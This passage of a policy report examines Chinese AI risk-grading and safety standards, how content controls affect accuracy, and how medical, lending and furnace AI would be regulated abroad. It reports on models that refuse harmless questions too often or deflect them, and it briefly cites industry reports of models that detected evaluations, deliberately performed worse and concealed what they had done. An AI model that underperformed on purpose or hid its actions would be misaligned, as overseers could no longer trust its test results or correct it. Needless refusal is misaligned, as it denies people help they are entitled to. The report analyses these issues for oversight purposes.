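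None of the published AI tests described above measures how often a model proposes a dangerous setting, and the samples in GB/T 45288 are too small to measure this well. If a model makes no dangerous proposals in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. With 200 trials, that limit is 1.5%, which would still allow about two dangerous proposals a day. Running the same 200 questions three times adds little, because the model sees no new situations.

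To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the mill would need about 30,000 proposals without a dangerous one. It could collect them by letting the model make proposals while operators continue to run the furnace, which would take about 208 days. Proposals made ten minutes apart resemble each other, so even this may be too short. Normal operation also includes few emergencies, so engineers would need a simulator to test other dangers:

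- a temperature sensor that sticks at its last reading
- a proposal that arrives after conditions have changed
- a series of small, individually safe changes that together overheat the furnace
- an ageing furnace lining that makes the training data out of date

If the supplier replaced the model after six months, the mill would have to start the 208 days again.

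## Draft standards that grade AI applications by risk and sector

On July 15, 2026, TC260 published a draft national standard that would grade AI applications from different sectors on the same scale. Under the NFRA's Opinions, a bank's loan assistant is high-risk, and a nodule detector is usually a Class III medical device. A model that sets a furnace's gas flow has no official grade, although it may be the most dangerous of the three.

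*Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) translates *anquan* in the draft's title as "security", but the draft also covers physical and ethical harm.

### How the draft assigns a grade

Developers and operators would grade their own applications. According to China Briefing, they would first classify each application by scenario (the sector and setting), task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and capability (including how much it does without human involvement).

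They then estimate how likely the risks are and how severe the harm would be, and choose one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. If parts of the assessment point to different levels, the strictest one applies.

An appendix lists risks in five domains. For the furnace, they might include:

- cyber systems: an attacker reaches the mill's network through the model
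- information: the model leaks production data
- the physical world: unburned gas explodes
- cognition and derivative risks: operators forget how to run the furnace themselves
- ethics: the mill blames an operator for a setting that the model chose

This list is much broader than the one in GB/T 45654, where most of the 31 risks concern what a model writes.

The strictest-result rule prevents low grades in four domains from offsetting a deadly risk in the fifth, as they would in an average. But it also makes overgrading more likely. Suppose an application deserves the same level in all five domains, and an assessor has a 10% chance of grading each one too high. If the errors are independent, the chance that the overall grade is too high is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

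A single grade also doesn't show why an application is risky. A furnace model could be graded "major" because it might burn someone, and a companion chatbot could get the same grade because lonely users might come to depend on it. The two would need different safeguards.

### Grading a triage assistant and a bank search tool

Suppose a hospital uses a triage assistant that reads patients' typed symptoms and recommends a department and an urgency level, and a bank uses an internal search tool that finds and summarises passages from its policy manuals for staff. The grades below are illustrations based on the draft's factors, not official results.

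| Domain | Triage assistant | Bank search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | General: an attacker disrupts bookings | General: an attacker reads internal manuals |
| Information | Relatively serious: patients' symptoms leak | General: staff get a wrong summary of a rule |
| Physical world | Major: a patient with a heart attack waits too long | Low |
| Cognition and derivative risks | General: patients trust the tool and delay seeing a doctor | Low: staff stop reading the manuals |
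| Ethics | General: the tool works worse for people who write in dialect | Low |
| Overall | Major | General |

The triage assistant's grade depends on one cell, which in turn depends on what "likely" means. Suppose the assistant handles 200,000 conversations a year, of which 1,000 involve an emergency. It misses 1% of the emergencies, or ten, and one of those ten patients suffers serious harm. The chance of serious harm is low per conversation, at one in 200,000, but the hospital should expect about one case a year, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. A supplier that measures risk per conversation and a hospital that measures it per year could honestly reach different grades.

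Human review makes the grade even harder to decide. If a nurse checks every recommendation and catches eight of the ten missed emergencies, the hospital should expect one serious case every five years, which might justify a grade of "relatively serious". If the nurse catches only two, the hospital should expect four in five years. China Briefing advises companies to design products and human oversight around a target level. This is sensible if the oversight works, but a company could add a reviewer mainly to get a lower grade.

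The bank mainly has to judge which data and uses the application covers. If the tool can search customers' files as well as manuals, a leak would be much more serious. If credit officers use its summaries to decide on loans, the tool may also be high-risk under the NFRA's list, whatever its grade under TC260's draft.

### What a grade would require

The grading draft provides a method for grading, but the clearest consequence of a grade appears in TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a practice guide on the safe use of AI in any sector. TC260 released the guide as a draft for comment in January, and it uses the same five levels. Its drafters include the NHC's statistics centre, two of the largest state-owned banks and agencies for education, broadcasting and emergency management, so institutions that use AI had a larger role in drafting it than in drafting GB/T 45654.

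Under the guide, an organisation planning an AI application grades it and then assesses the safety maturity of every party that builds, deploys or runs it. Each party's maturity level must be at least as high as the application's grade. If a party falls short, it must improve or the organisation must replace it.

If the triage assistant is rated "major", the fourth risk level, the supplier and the hospital would both need a maturity level of at least four. A hospital at level two would have to hire more specialists or pay the supplier to run the system. Small hospitals would probably pay the supplier, and would then know less about a tool they may still be responsible for. The rule also depends on level-four organisations being able to handle level-four risks, but the guide gives no evidence that they can.

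The tests in the guide depend on what the application does.

| Task | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Generating content | Protection against illegal, misleading, inaccurate or tampered output |
| Controlling physical devices | Unplanned collisions, violent shaking and frequent stalling |
| Making major decisions | Explainability, transparency, stability when inputs are disturbed, and backdoors |

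The second row suits robots much better than furnaces. A model could fill a furnace with unburned gas and still pass, because nothing would collide, shake or stall. An assessor who treated the gas settings as major decisions would test the model more usefully, for example by feeding it faulty temperature readings.

The organisation compares the results with the level of safety it planned, and the guide sets no pass marks of its own. If the application falls slightly short, developers adjust the model and test again. If it falls far short, they return to the design stage. The organisation must repeat the tests every year and after a major incident or significant change in the application's use, intelligence or scale.

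The guide also says organisations should plan ways to take over with one click, return to an earlier version and shut the system down if safeguards fail. They should name the person with primary responsibility and record key decisions, such as the choice of model. Where lives are at stake, the guide encourages them to arrange unconditional relief for victims of major accidents in advance, because models are hard to explain and fault is hard to establish. Such relief could help a patient harmed by a chatbot more than a right to sue, but the guide does not require it or set an amount.

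### The documents for each sector

The practice guide is the general part of a series. An organisation would follow it along with any document for its own field.

TC260 published drafts for healthcare and education in June 2026, with comments due by June 24. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reports that the healthcare draft requires doctors to review and confirm AI output, including diagnoses and treatment plans, and to consider the patient's medical history and lifestyle. Hospitals should tell patients how far AI is involved in their care, and patients may refuse it.

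Unlike the NHC's 2022 rules, this would also cover doctors who consult a model with the patient in the room. A hospital that replaced its triage desk with a chatbot would need to keep some staff for patients who exercised their right to refuse it. It is less clear whether a doctor must confirm a chatbot's advice to visit the cardiology department, since that advice is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment plan.

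On July 18, TC260's AI working group met in Shanghai and voted on whether to move six more documents to the comment stage. They cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government, according to a Sina post, *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). The six are national guidance documents, unlike the June practice guides, so health and education may have two texts each unless TC260 merges them. China Briefing reports that TC260 was also looking for participants in July to draft the finance, healthcare and broadcasting documents, which suggests much of the work remained. TC260 does not seem to have published any of the six since.

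The working group also discussed a standard on basic safety requirements for AI agents. Unlike the six sector documents, this one would be mandatory. A hospital agent that books appointments or a bank agent that moves money could therefore face binding technical requirements before any sector document on AI takes effect.

TC260's ethics guide applies to every sector. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) describes the April draft, which covers AI's relationship with people, society and nature at every stage of use. China Briefing dates the guide itself to May. The practice guide makes ethical effects part of the first planning decision, which is whether to use AI, so a hospital would have to consider them before grading the risk of any AI application.

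### The guidelines for government

Government departments already have a sector document, the October 2025 *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. In it, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the NDRC describe 13 uses, from answering the public's questions to warning of natural disasters.

For common uses such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should choose only models that have a CAC filing and a proven record on the market. For specialised work such as law enforcement, they may train their own. In both cases, the model may only assist staff. Departments must test it before launch, display a warning about its limits and label its output. For services to the public, they should check answers with a suitable method, such as human review or comparing the output of several models.

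Comparing models' answers reveals an invented answer only if the answers differ. Two models trained on the same outdated web page might give the same wrong pension age. The guidelines set no error limit, so a department could launch a service that answers one in 20 pension questions incorrectly.

Counties should in principle use models from higher levels of government rather than build their own. This saves money and leaves safety work to larger teams, but it also spreads mistakes. If a province's model misstates the rules for a disability allowance, residents of every county that uses it may get the same wrong answer.

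The guidelines also direct departments to develop a graded governance system for their models but do not define the grades. TC260's draft could supply those definitions.

### Other scales already in use

Companies may have to distinguish between several grades. Since November 1, 2026, they have been able to use YD/T 7173-2026, an industry standard approved by MIIT, which grades AI risks as low, medium, high or severe. Yicai's *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (2026) gives a small financial loss as an example of low risk, and a halt to an organisation's key business or a leak of its critical data as examples of severe risk. These examples describe harm to organisations, so a hospital would have to decide for itself how to grade an injury to a patient. CAICT, which led the drafting, plans trials in finance and medicine.

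Xinhua's website and CAICT have released a guide to AI assistants that has five levels, like TC260's draft. According to Xinhua's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026), L5 is the best protected, whereas the fifth level in TC260's draft is the most dangerous, so a hospital manager could easily misread "level 5" in a sales brochure. The guide requires human review of an assistant's financial operations and bars its medical advice from replacing a licensed doctor's. It also recommends building assistants on authoritative sources, advice in which Xinhua has an interest because it promotes its own database for the purpose.

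TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework connects several of these documents. The practice guide refers organisations to version 2.0, released in September 2025, to identify risks. That version groups risks into three types: risks within the technology, risks from its use, and derivative risks, which are wider effects on society. It also added the possible loss of human control over AI as a risk.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework lists scenario, intelligence and scale of use as grading factors. The July draft classifies by task instead of scale, although scale could still affect its estimates of probability and severity. The difference matters for medicine because an error rate that harms one patient a year in one hospital would harm about 900 a year in 900 hospitals of the same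 size.

The new framework also cites industry reports of models that detected they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. This is a problem for any test that a grade might rely on, because if a model behaves differently during its yearly test, a good result may not predict how it behaves with patients.

### The deadline and what is still a draft

The deadline for comments on the grading draft is probably September 13, 2026, although China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard* (2026) both give the year as 2027. China Briefing treats the resulting 14-month period as a sign that TC260 expects many comments. The 2026 date is exactly 60 days after the draft came out, and TC260 also allowed exactly 60 days, from August 26 to October 25, for a later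 batch of seven draft standards listed by USITO (2026), an American technology trade group in Beijing. The two publications could have repeated a mistake in the original notice.

If the deadline was in 2026, the consultation is over. GB/T 45654 took 11 months from draft to publication and another six to take effect. At the same pace, the grading standard would come out in June 2027 and apply from December 2027.

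| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What follows from a grade |
|---|---|---|
| Grading standard | Draft | No duty yet |
| General practice guide | Draft of January 2026 | Each party's maturity should match the grade |
| Ethics guide | Dated May 2026 | No known duty |
| Healthcare and education practice guides | Drafts of June 2026 | No known duty |
| Six sector guidance documents | In preparation | Not yet clear |
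| Mandatory standard on agents | In preparation | Not yet clear |
| Government guidelines | Issued October 2025 | Departments define their own grades |
| YD/T 7173-2026 | In force since November 2026, voluntary | Companies analyse and respond to the risks they grade |

Companies therefore have no legal duty to grade their applications on TC260's scale. China Briefing expects that regulators may later impose stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements on applications at the higher levels. That would make the grades more useful but also give companies a stronger reason to grade their own products too low.

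## How content requirements affect the testing of accuracy and reliability

GB/T 45654-2025 combines political content, discrimination, privacy and accuracy in a single score, the qualified rate. Only two of its 31 risks, gross inaccuracy and failure to help the user, mainly concern answer quality. Their effect on the score depends on how many questions a developer writes about them.

### Forty questions in 2,000

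The standard's appendix recommends at least 20 questions for each of these two risks, or 40 in a bank of 2,000. Suppose a medical model fails all 40 and answers the other 1,960 cleanly. Its qualified rate on the whole bank is:

(2,000 − 40) / 2,000 = 98%

The pass mark is 90%, and each check uses a sample of at least 1,000 questions. A sample of 1,000 would usually include about 20 of the 40 questions the model answers badly, so the model could give another 80 bad answers and still pass. Even if the sample included all 40, the model would score 96% if it gave no other bad answers.

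Some medical errors could also count as false and harmful information (at least 50 questions) or as a danger to someone's health (at least 20). A model that failed all of these questions as well would still score 94.5%.

A conscientious supplier can write more questions about accuracy, but this makes the test harder to pass. The table shows the qualified rate of a model whose only mistakes are about accuracy.

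| Accuracy questions in a bank of 2,000 | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, the minimum | 99.8% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| 200 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| 910, the most that the other minimums allow | 95.5% | 86.4% | 54.5% |

A model that gets 30% of its medical questions wrong passes easily if the test includes the minimum number of them and fails if it includes the maximum. A supplier who wants to launch therefore has a reason to test accuracy as little as possible.

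The minimum also makes improvement hard to detect. Raising the share of correct medical answers from 50% to 90% would add only 0.8 percentage points to the qualified rate. For a model that scores about 93% overall, this gain is smaller than the margin of error in a sample of 1,000.

These figures show what the written test allows, but not that bad medical models reach patients this way, because officials also run their own tests with unpublished questions.

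### Errors in the training data

Under the standard, a developer redoes a batch of functional annotations in the training data if it contains inaccuracies, but discards the batch if it contains illegal or harmful content.

Suppose doctors write 10,000 model answers about medicines, and ten (0.1%) break the content rules. A spot check of 500 answers has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them, and the supplier would then lose the whole batch. To avoid this, the supplier might remove borderline answers beforehand, including useful ones about sexual health or suicide.

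The difference in cost may be smaller than it looks, because annotating 10,000 answers again is also expensive. Correcting a wrong dose instead of discarding the question also makes some sense. The 5% limit on illegal or harmful content in a data source is harder to defend, because it mainly covers the 29 risks other than inaccuracy and unhelpfulness. A forum where 40% of the posts recommend useless but harmless remedies could pass, while an archive of sound medical articles would fail if 6% of them broke the content rules.

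### Questions outside the model's field

If the developer of a specialised model omits subjects outside the model's field from the bank of questions it should answer, the developer must include those subjects in the bank of questions it should refuse.

A medical chatbot whose supplier has excluded history as a topic loses a mark if it correctly tells a patient when the Tang dynasty began, whereas a general model would lose a mark for refusing to answer.

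This effect can be large enough to make a model fail. The refusal bank needs at least 500 questions, of which 340 must cover the 17 risks of values violations and discrimination. If the supplier uses harmless questions outside medicine for the other 160, a sample of 300 will include about 96 of them. To pass, the model can answer at most 15 of the 300. If it answered a fifth of the harmless questions, or about 19, it would fail even if it refused every dangerous request.

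The supplier could add far fewer such questions, because the appendix sets no minimum for them. The rule also conflicts with the standard's main text, which requires refusal only for questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content. In CSET's translation, "all other questions shall be answered". The main text should prevail because the appendix is only for reference, but the refusal tests and their pass marks are in the appendix.

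A politically sensitive health event is harder to classify. Suppose a province recalls a faulty vaccine, parents protest, and one of them consults a hospital's chatbot.

| Parent's question | Under the main text | Likely choice of a cautious supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Does my child need another dose? | Answer | Answer, unless a filter blocks the vaccine's name |
| How did the faulty vaccine get approved? | Answer | Refuse as outside medicine |
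| How can parents petition together for compensation? | Probably answer | Refuse as a threat to social stability |

The first question matters most for the child's health, but it may contain the same words as the other two. A filter that matches only the name of the vaccine would block all three.

The coronavirus pandemic raises the same problem. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a study of internal differences between models, includes a neutral question about the origins of the coronavirus among 30 prompts for measuring alignment with Chinese government positions. A supplier could classify that question under health, history or national image, and might expect its model to answer, refuse or repeat the official position depending on the classification.

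The test may never reveal the choice, because the supplier writes the questions. In the main bank, a refusal normally counts as clean because it contains no prohibited content, unless the grader marks it as unhelpful. Refusals do count against the model in the bank of questions it is expected to answer, but the supplier can leave out questions about the vaccine.

### Do content controls make answers less accurate?

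Some Chinese models give much less correct information than American ones on political questions. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, repeating them in 100 separate conversations with most models. The table gives the results in Chinese.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
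|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10%, GPT models only |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts or replaced them with false ones. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM had about the same rate of complete inaccuracy as the GPT models, so the evidence that Chinese models refuse more often is stronger than the evidence that they give more false answers.

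Censorship rules are only one possible cause. Chinese models are trained on text from a censored internet and may have less information about banned subjects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some apparent refusals were statements that the model did not know the politician in question. The language of a prompt affects American models too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to Beijing's positions when researchers questioned them in Chinese.

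Pan and Xu tried to separate these causes. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that general weakness was not the main reason for it. Switching from English to Chinese also made less difference than switching from an American to a Chinese model. But they make no causal claim, because they could not observe the same models without the regulations.

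In a later experiment that varied the request rather than the model, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the place names and the word for the government in requests for help with lawful political activity. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. Requests that could help people organise were also refused more often than those that only expressed an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. This suggests that the parent who asked about a joint petition would be more likely to be refused than one who only criticised the recall.

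The same study's comparison between countries is weaker. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but randomly relabelling the models produced a difference at least that large about 24% of the time. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the two most permissive American models.

Liu and colleagues also found that when the requests were in Chinese, the Chinese models shifted from open refusal towards deflection, so refusal rates alone understate how often a model fails to help. A parent who asks about another dose, for example, might get a polite paragraph about the importance of vaccination and not notice that it never answers the question.

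### How far the effect spreads

Content controls matter more to hospitals and factories if the controls affect answers to non-political questions. In one example from Pan and Xu, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, tested this more systematically. Four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about 36 countries, with Taiwan analysed separately. Anthropic's Claude then scored how far each answer had shifted from the country in question to China or its official positions. On the ten most affected topics, the average rate of serious diversion was 24% in English and 59% in Chinese.

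| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

Developers of all four models work under the same Chinese rules, so the differences must come partly from the developers' own choices or from how users access the models. The experiment used OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various hosts, and some hosts may have added their own instructions. The experiment also ran each question only once in each language.

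All four models gave clear answers to questions about food, geography, education and most economic and technological subjects. This suggests that a chatbot that explains blood tests would rarely raise political topics, although the experiment did not test medical advice.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

The American security company CrowdStrike found an effect on a technical task, writing code, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, pairing each with 121 descriptions of the customer that had nothing to do with the code. They ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all.

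Without any such description, 19% of the code was vulnerable to attack. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some of these cases, it had already produced a detailed plan before refusing.

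The researchers used the downloadable model without DeepSeek's online filters, so the behaviour came from the model itself. A hospital or factory that ran the model on its own computers would therefore still encounter it. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger effects. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other research in which models trained on R1's output also acquired its political censorship. A medical supplier that starts with one of these models may inherit the problem without adding any political training.

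DeepSeek's online service can add another layer of content control. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit using 646 sensitive topics, found that the service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A hospital app that relied on this service would need a way to help a patient whose question triggered the error.

The size of the effect CrowdStrike reports is uncertain. Each description had 250 answers, so the difference of 8.2 points has a margin of error of about 7 points, and probably more because the same tasks recur. With 120 comparisons, about six would look statistically significant by chance, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. But it reports significant effects for several related triggers, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and chance is less likely to produce that pattern.

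A language model graded the code. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded. CrowdStrike does not report whether the grader could see the customer description, which might have influenced its grading too.

CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells protection against insecure software. It suggests that training the model to follow political rules may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad behaviour in general, but acknowledges that this is speculation. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

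The finding is worth testing in China because factories and hospitals in Tibet are ordinary customers for Chinese suppliers. If the effect extended to medicine, the same model could give patients in Tibet worse advice than patients in Shanghai.

### Can accuracy stay the same?

Outside politics, strict content controls and good performance can coexist. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested nine newer models for use in education. Three of the four general-purpose Chinese models refused 95% to 99% of the requests that models should refuse under the benchmark, compared with 40% to 50% for the American models. The gap was 28.9 percentage points larger for content specific to China's rules than for content harmful anywhere. Yet on general ability, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.5 out of 100, slightly above GPT-5.4 at 86.4.

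One result from the same benchmark seems to conflict with this, as models with higher safety scores tended to score lower on practical teaching. The correlation was −0.83, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But the teaching test had only 45 items, and the nine models differ in many other ways.

Two versions of one education model, InnoSpark, allow a closer comparison. Its developers gave Safe-InnoSpark additional safety training.

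| Test | InnoSpark | Safe-InnoSpark |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 78.0 | 87.6 |
| General ability | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| Practical teaching | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| Educational judgment | 65.9 | 65.2 |

Safety scores rose by almost ten points and teaching scores hardly changed, so the correlation across the nine models probably exaggerates the trade-off. But general ability fell by six points. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the safety training covered more than political content, so the effect of political rules alone on performance remains unknown.

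Ordinary safety training can also make a medical model refuse too often. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that models learn to refuse prompts containing words that were common in harmful training examples, including harmless words. A model trained on many dangerous requests about overdoses may refuse to tell a parent how much paracetamol is safe.

Excessive refusal is common enough in health that *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,920 harmless but borderline questions in seven health categories. *CSSBench* (2026) measures excessive refusal by small models in Chinese, and covers both medical misinformation and political safety. It argues that English-focused benchmarks miss adversarial patterns specific to Chinese. A hospital that wants to know why its chatbot refuses too much would need to test for both medical and political causes.

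An evaluator could adapt Liu and colleagues' method by asking the same medical questions with and without a sensitive detail, such as a patient's home in Lhasa instead of Chengdu. If the two sets of questions were independent, each would need about 680 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. Using the same questions in both versions would probably reduce that number. None of the studies above tried this with medical advice, so they don't show whether content controls affect its accuracy.

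### Does a narrow scope help?

A supplier might hope to avoid the trade-off by building a model that discusses only medicine. The supplier would then have fewer political questions to handle and could focus on clinical accuracy.

The evidence for better accuracy is mixed. In Bian and colleagues' study, extra training on medical ethics improved Qwen's score, but the test questions resembled the training questions. InnoSpark and Safe-InnoSpark did not lead either of the two education tests in ELBench, and they ranked last on educational judgment. Jiang and colleagues suggest that general models may already have learned most of the public teaching material that specialised training would add.

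These results concern specialised training, not limits on what a product may do. A chatbot that can only choose from 20 hospital departments has little opportunity to produce political content, and testers can check its choices thoroughly. The same model with an open text box can still discuss anything.

Training a medical model to refuse everything outside medicine could make it less useful for patients. It might learn to refuse any question that names a place or an official body, including one about which hospitals offer a vaccine. A separate filter that sends such questions to hospital staff would be safer than a refusal, as long as the staff reply.

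### Refusal in clinical ethics

Clinical ethics also limits what a medical model should say, but for different reasons from state content rules. Suppose the parents of a 14-year-old with cancer ask a chatbot to help them hide the diagnosis from their child. The request breaks no political rule, but a good answer has to account for the child's interests, the parents' authority and the doctor's duties. A flat refusal might leave the family without help.

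Jin, Ying and colleagues built MedES, a benchmark for such problems, from 260 Chinese medical, ethical and legal sources. The most detailed Chinese study of refusal in this setting is GUARDIAN, which the newspaper China Science Daily describes in *生成式医学人工智能伦理治理须加强* (2026). It began with an expert consensus on generative AI in medicine, in which 39 specialists in fields including medicine, ethics, AI and law agreed on 28 recommendations after two rounds of consultation. One recommendation covers a patient's right to refuse AI involvement.

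GUARDIAN used 53 scenarios in Chinese about conflicts in the care of children, based on the recommendations that a single answer could test. Twelve AI systems responded to every scenario, giving 636 first answers. Eighteen experts each rated all the answers without knowing which system had written them, producing 11,448 ratings. Seven experts then settled the ratings for answers on which agreement was low.

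The study treats both too little and too much caution as possible failures. Raters considered whether a system should have answered, refused, asked for more information or passed the case to a person. They also judged whether it respected the roles of the patient, the family and the doctor. The study separately analysed deference, meaning whether emotional appeals, claims of authority or official-sounding procedures led a system to give an unacceptable answer.

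China Science Daily reports no rates of refusal or deference and does not rank the systems, so its account supports GUARDIAN as a method of measurement but not the claim that Chinese medical models refuse too often or defer too easily. The study also did not include real patients or longer conversations. The scenarios and the scoring standard came largely from the same expert consensus, so a high score would mainly show agreement with those experts.

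GUARDIAN's approach to refusal is still better suited to medicine than the one in GB/T 45654. The national standard puts test questions into two banks, one for questions the model should refuse and one for questions it should answer. A doctor often needs to do something in between, such as declining to suggest a dose but telling the patient to call an ambulance.

### The case for and against a common baseline

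The introduction to GB/T 45654 argues that generative AI has created many new risks and that services urgently need "safety baselines". Chinese authorities also present the rules as support for the industry. In its October 2025 report on generative AI, the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the country's domain name registry, wrote that the Interim Measures and related policies had laid a solid institutional foundation for healthy, orderly development. CAICT argues that growth will last only if developers build safety into it.

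A common baseline lets the CAC compare services from different fields, and developers don't have to learn a new definition of prohibited content for each field. It also helps because patients ask medical chatbots about other subjects, and a model that gives good medical advice could still insult an ethnic group or reveal someone's address.

Much of the list would be uncontroversial in other countries. CSET notes in its introduction to the standard's 2024 predecessor that risks such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information are widely recognised internationally, while the guidelines on China's political system and history are specific to its censored internet.

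The baseline also covers harm to physical and mental health. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, discusses this rule alongside the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide after a chatbot gave him detailed advice on how to do it. His parents are suing OpenAI. A ban on such advice is desirable, but a bare refusal could satisfy the ban without directing a suicidal person to help.

The main objection is that a model can score well on the baseline without performing its task well. The authorities could leave accuracy to sector regulators for registered diagnostic devices, but many medical chatbots are not devices, and the health authorities have set no accuracy standard for them. For these products, the baseline may be the only official test of the model's output.

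The standard could keep its 31 risks and still measure accuracy properly if it set a separate pass mark for accuracy in medical, financial and industrial services. Two hundred medical questions would be enough to give a useful overall score, and one doctor could grade the answers in about 17 hours at five minutes each.

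## The same products under American, European and British regulators

A supplier selling abroad would face different rules for three of the products described so far: a symptom chatbot for patients, an assistant that recommends decisions on small-business loans, and a model that sets the gas and air flows in a steel mill's furnace. American, European and British rules depend mainly on a product's purpose. None of the three jurisdictions has an equivalent of the CAC filing, in which officials test a public chatbot whatever its field.

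The table gives the rules as of early December 2026 and the starting dates of any that take effect later. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU government has authorised to check products before sale. Britain calls its equivalent an approved body.

| Product | Place | What triggers the main rules | Who tests | Main evidence | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom chatbot | US | Medical advice to patients, with exceptions in practice | Company, with FDA review if the FDA enforces its rules | Often a comparison with an older device | The FDA can approve planned changes in advance |
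| | EU | Medical purpose | Company and usually a notified body | Clinical evaluation | Notified body reviews significant changes |
| | UK | Medical purpose | Often the company alone | Clinical evaluation | Often the company decides |
| Loan assistant | US | Any credit decision | Bank | Accurate reasons for refusals | Bank decides |
| | EU | Scoring a person's credit, from December 2027 | Provider | File on risks, data and accuracy | New assessment after a substantial change |
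| | UK | A bank's use of a model | Bank's independent validators | Validation in proportion to risk | Bank revalidates |
| Furnace model | US | A serious workplace hazard | Employer and equipment maker | Hazard analysis | Employer usually decides |
| | EU | Sale of machinery, under new rules from January 2027 | Manufacturer, and sometimes a notified body | Risk assessment | New assessment if safety controls must change |
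| | UK | Sale and use of machinery | Manufacturer and employer | Risk assessment | Employer reassesses the risks |

None of these regimes sets a general minimum accuracy for models. Companies mostly choose their own targets and defend them to a regulator, a notified body or, after an accident, a court.

### When a symptom chatbot is a device

Chinese regulators decide whether a chatbot is a medical device largely by the data it processes, while American regulators look more at who receives its advice. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device under the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on January 29, 2026.

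The same software could go unregulated if it advised only doctors. It would also have to use medical information rather than scans or signals, support the doctor's judgment without directing it, and let the doctor check the basis for each recommendation. The guidance treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a signal. Chinese rules leave the status of a typed-in glucose value unclear.

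However, the FDA does not enforce its rules against some lower-risk software. Its list of such software includes symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions and when to see a professional, and questionnaires that recommend the right type of health facility. A symptom chatbot does both, so its supplier might be able to launch it without an application.

Relying on the exception would be risky because a language model, unlike a checklist with fixed questions, interprets free text and generates its own follow-up questions. The FDA could reasonably decide that the exception does not cover a chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to wait until morning.

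The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, is stricter for this product. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in Class IIa or higher, depending on how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient. A notified body examines the company's technical file and its clinical evaluation, a review of clinical data on the product or an equivalent one. Of the four systems, only the EU's would clearly require an independent check of the chatbot's medical evidence before launch.

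The EU's AI Act will add duties on risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. Companies were due to meet most of these "high-risk" requirements in August 2026 or August 2027. Amendments in force since July 27, 2026 postponed those deadlines because the technical standards were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains. The new deadline for AI in medical devices that need a notified body is August 2, 2028. Emergency patient triage is also on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which has a deadline of December 2, 2027.

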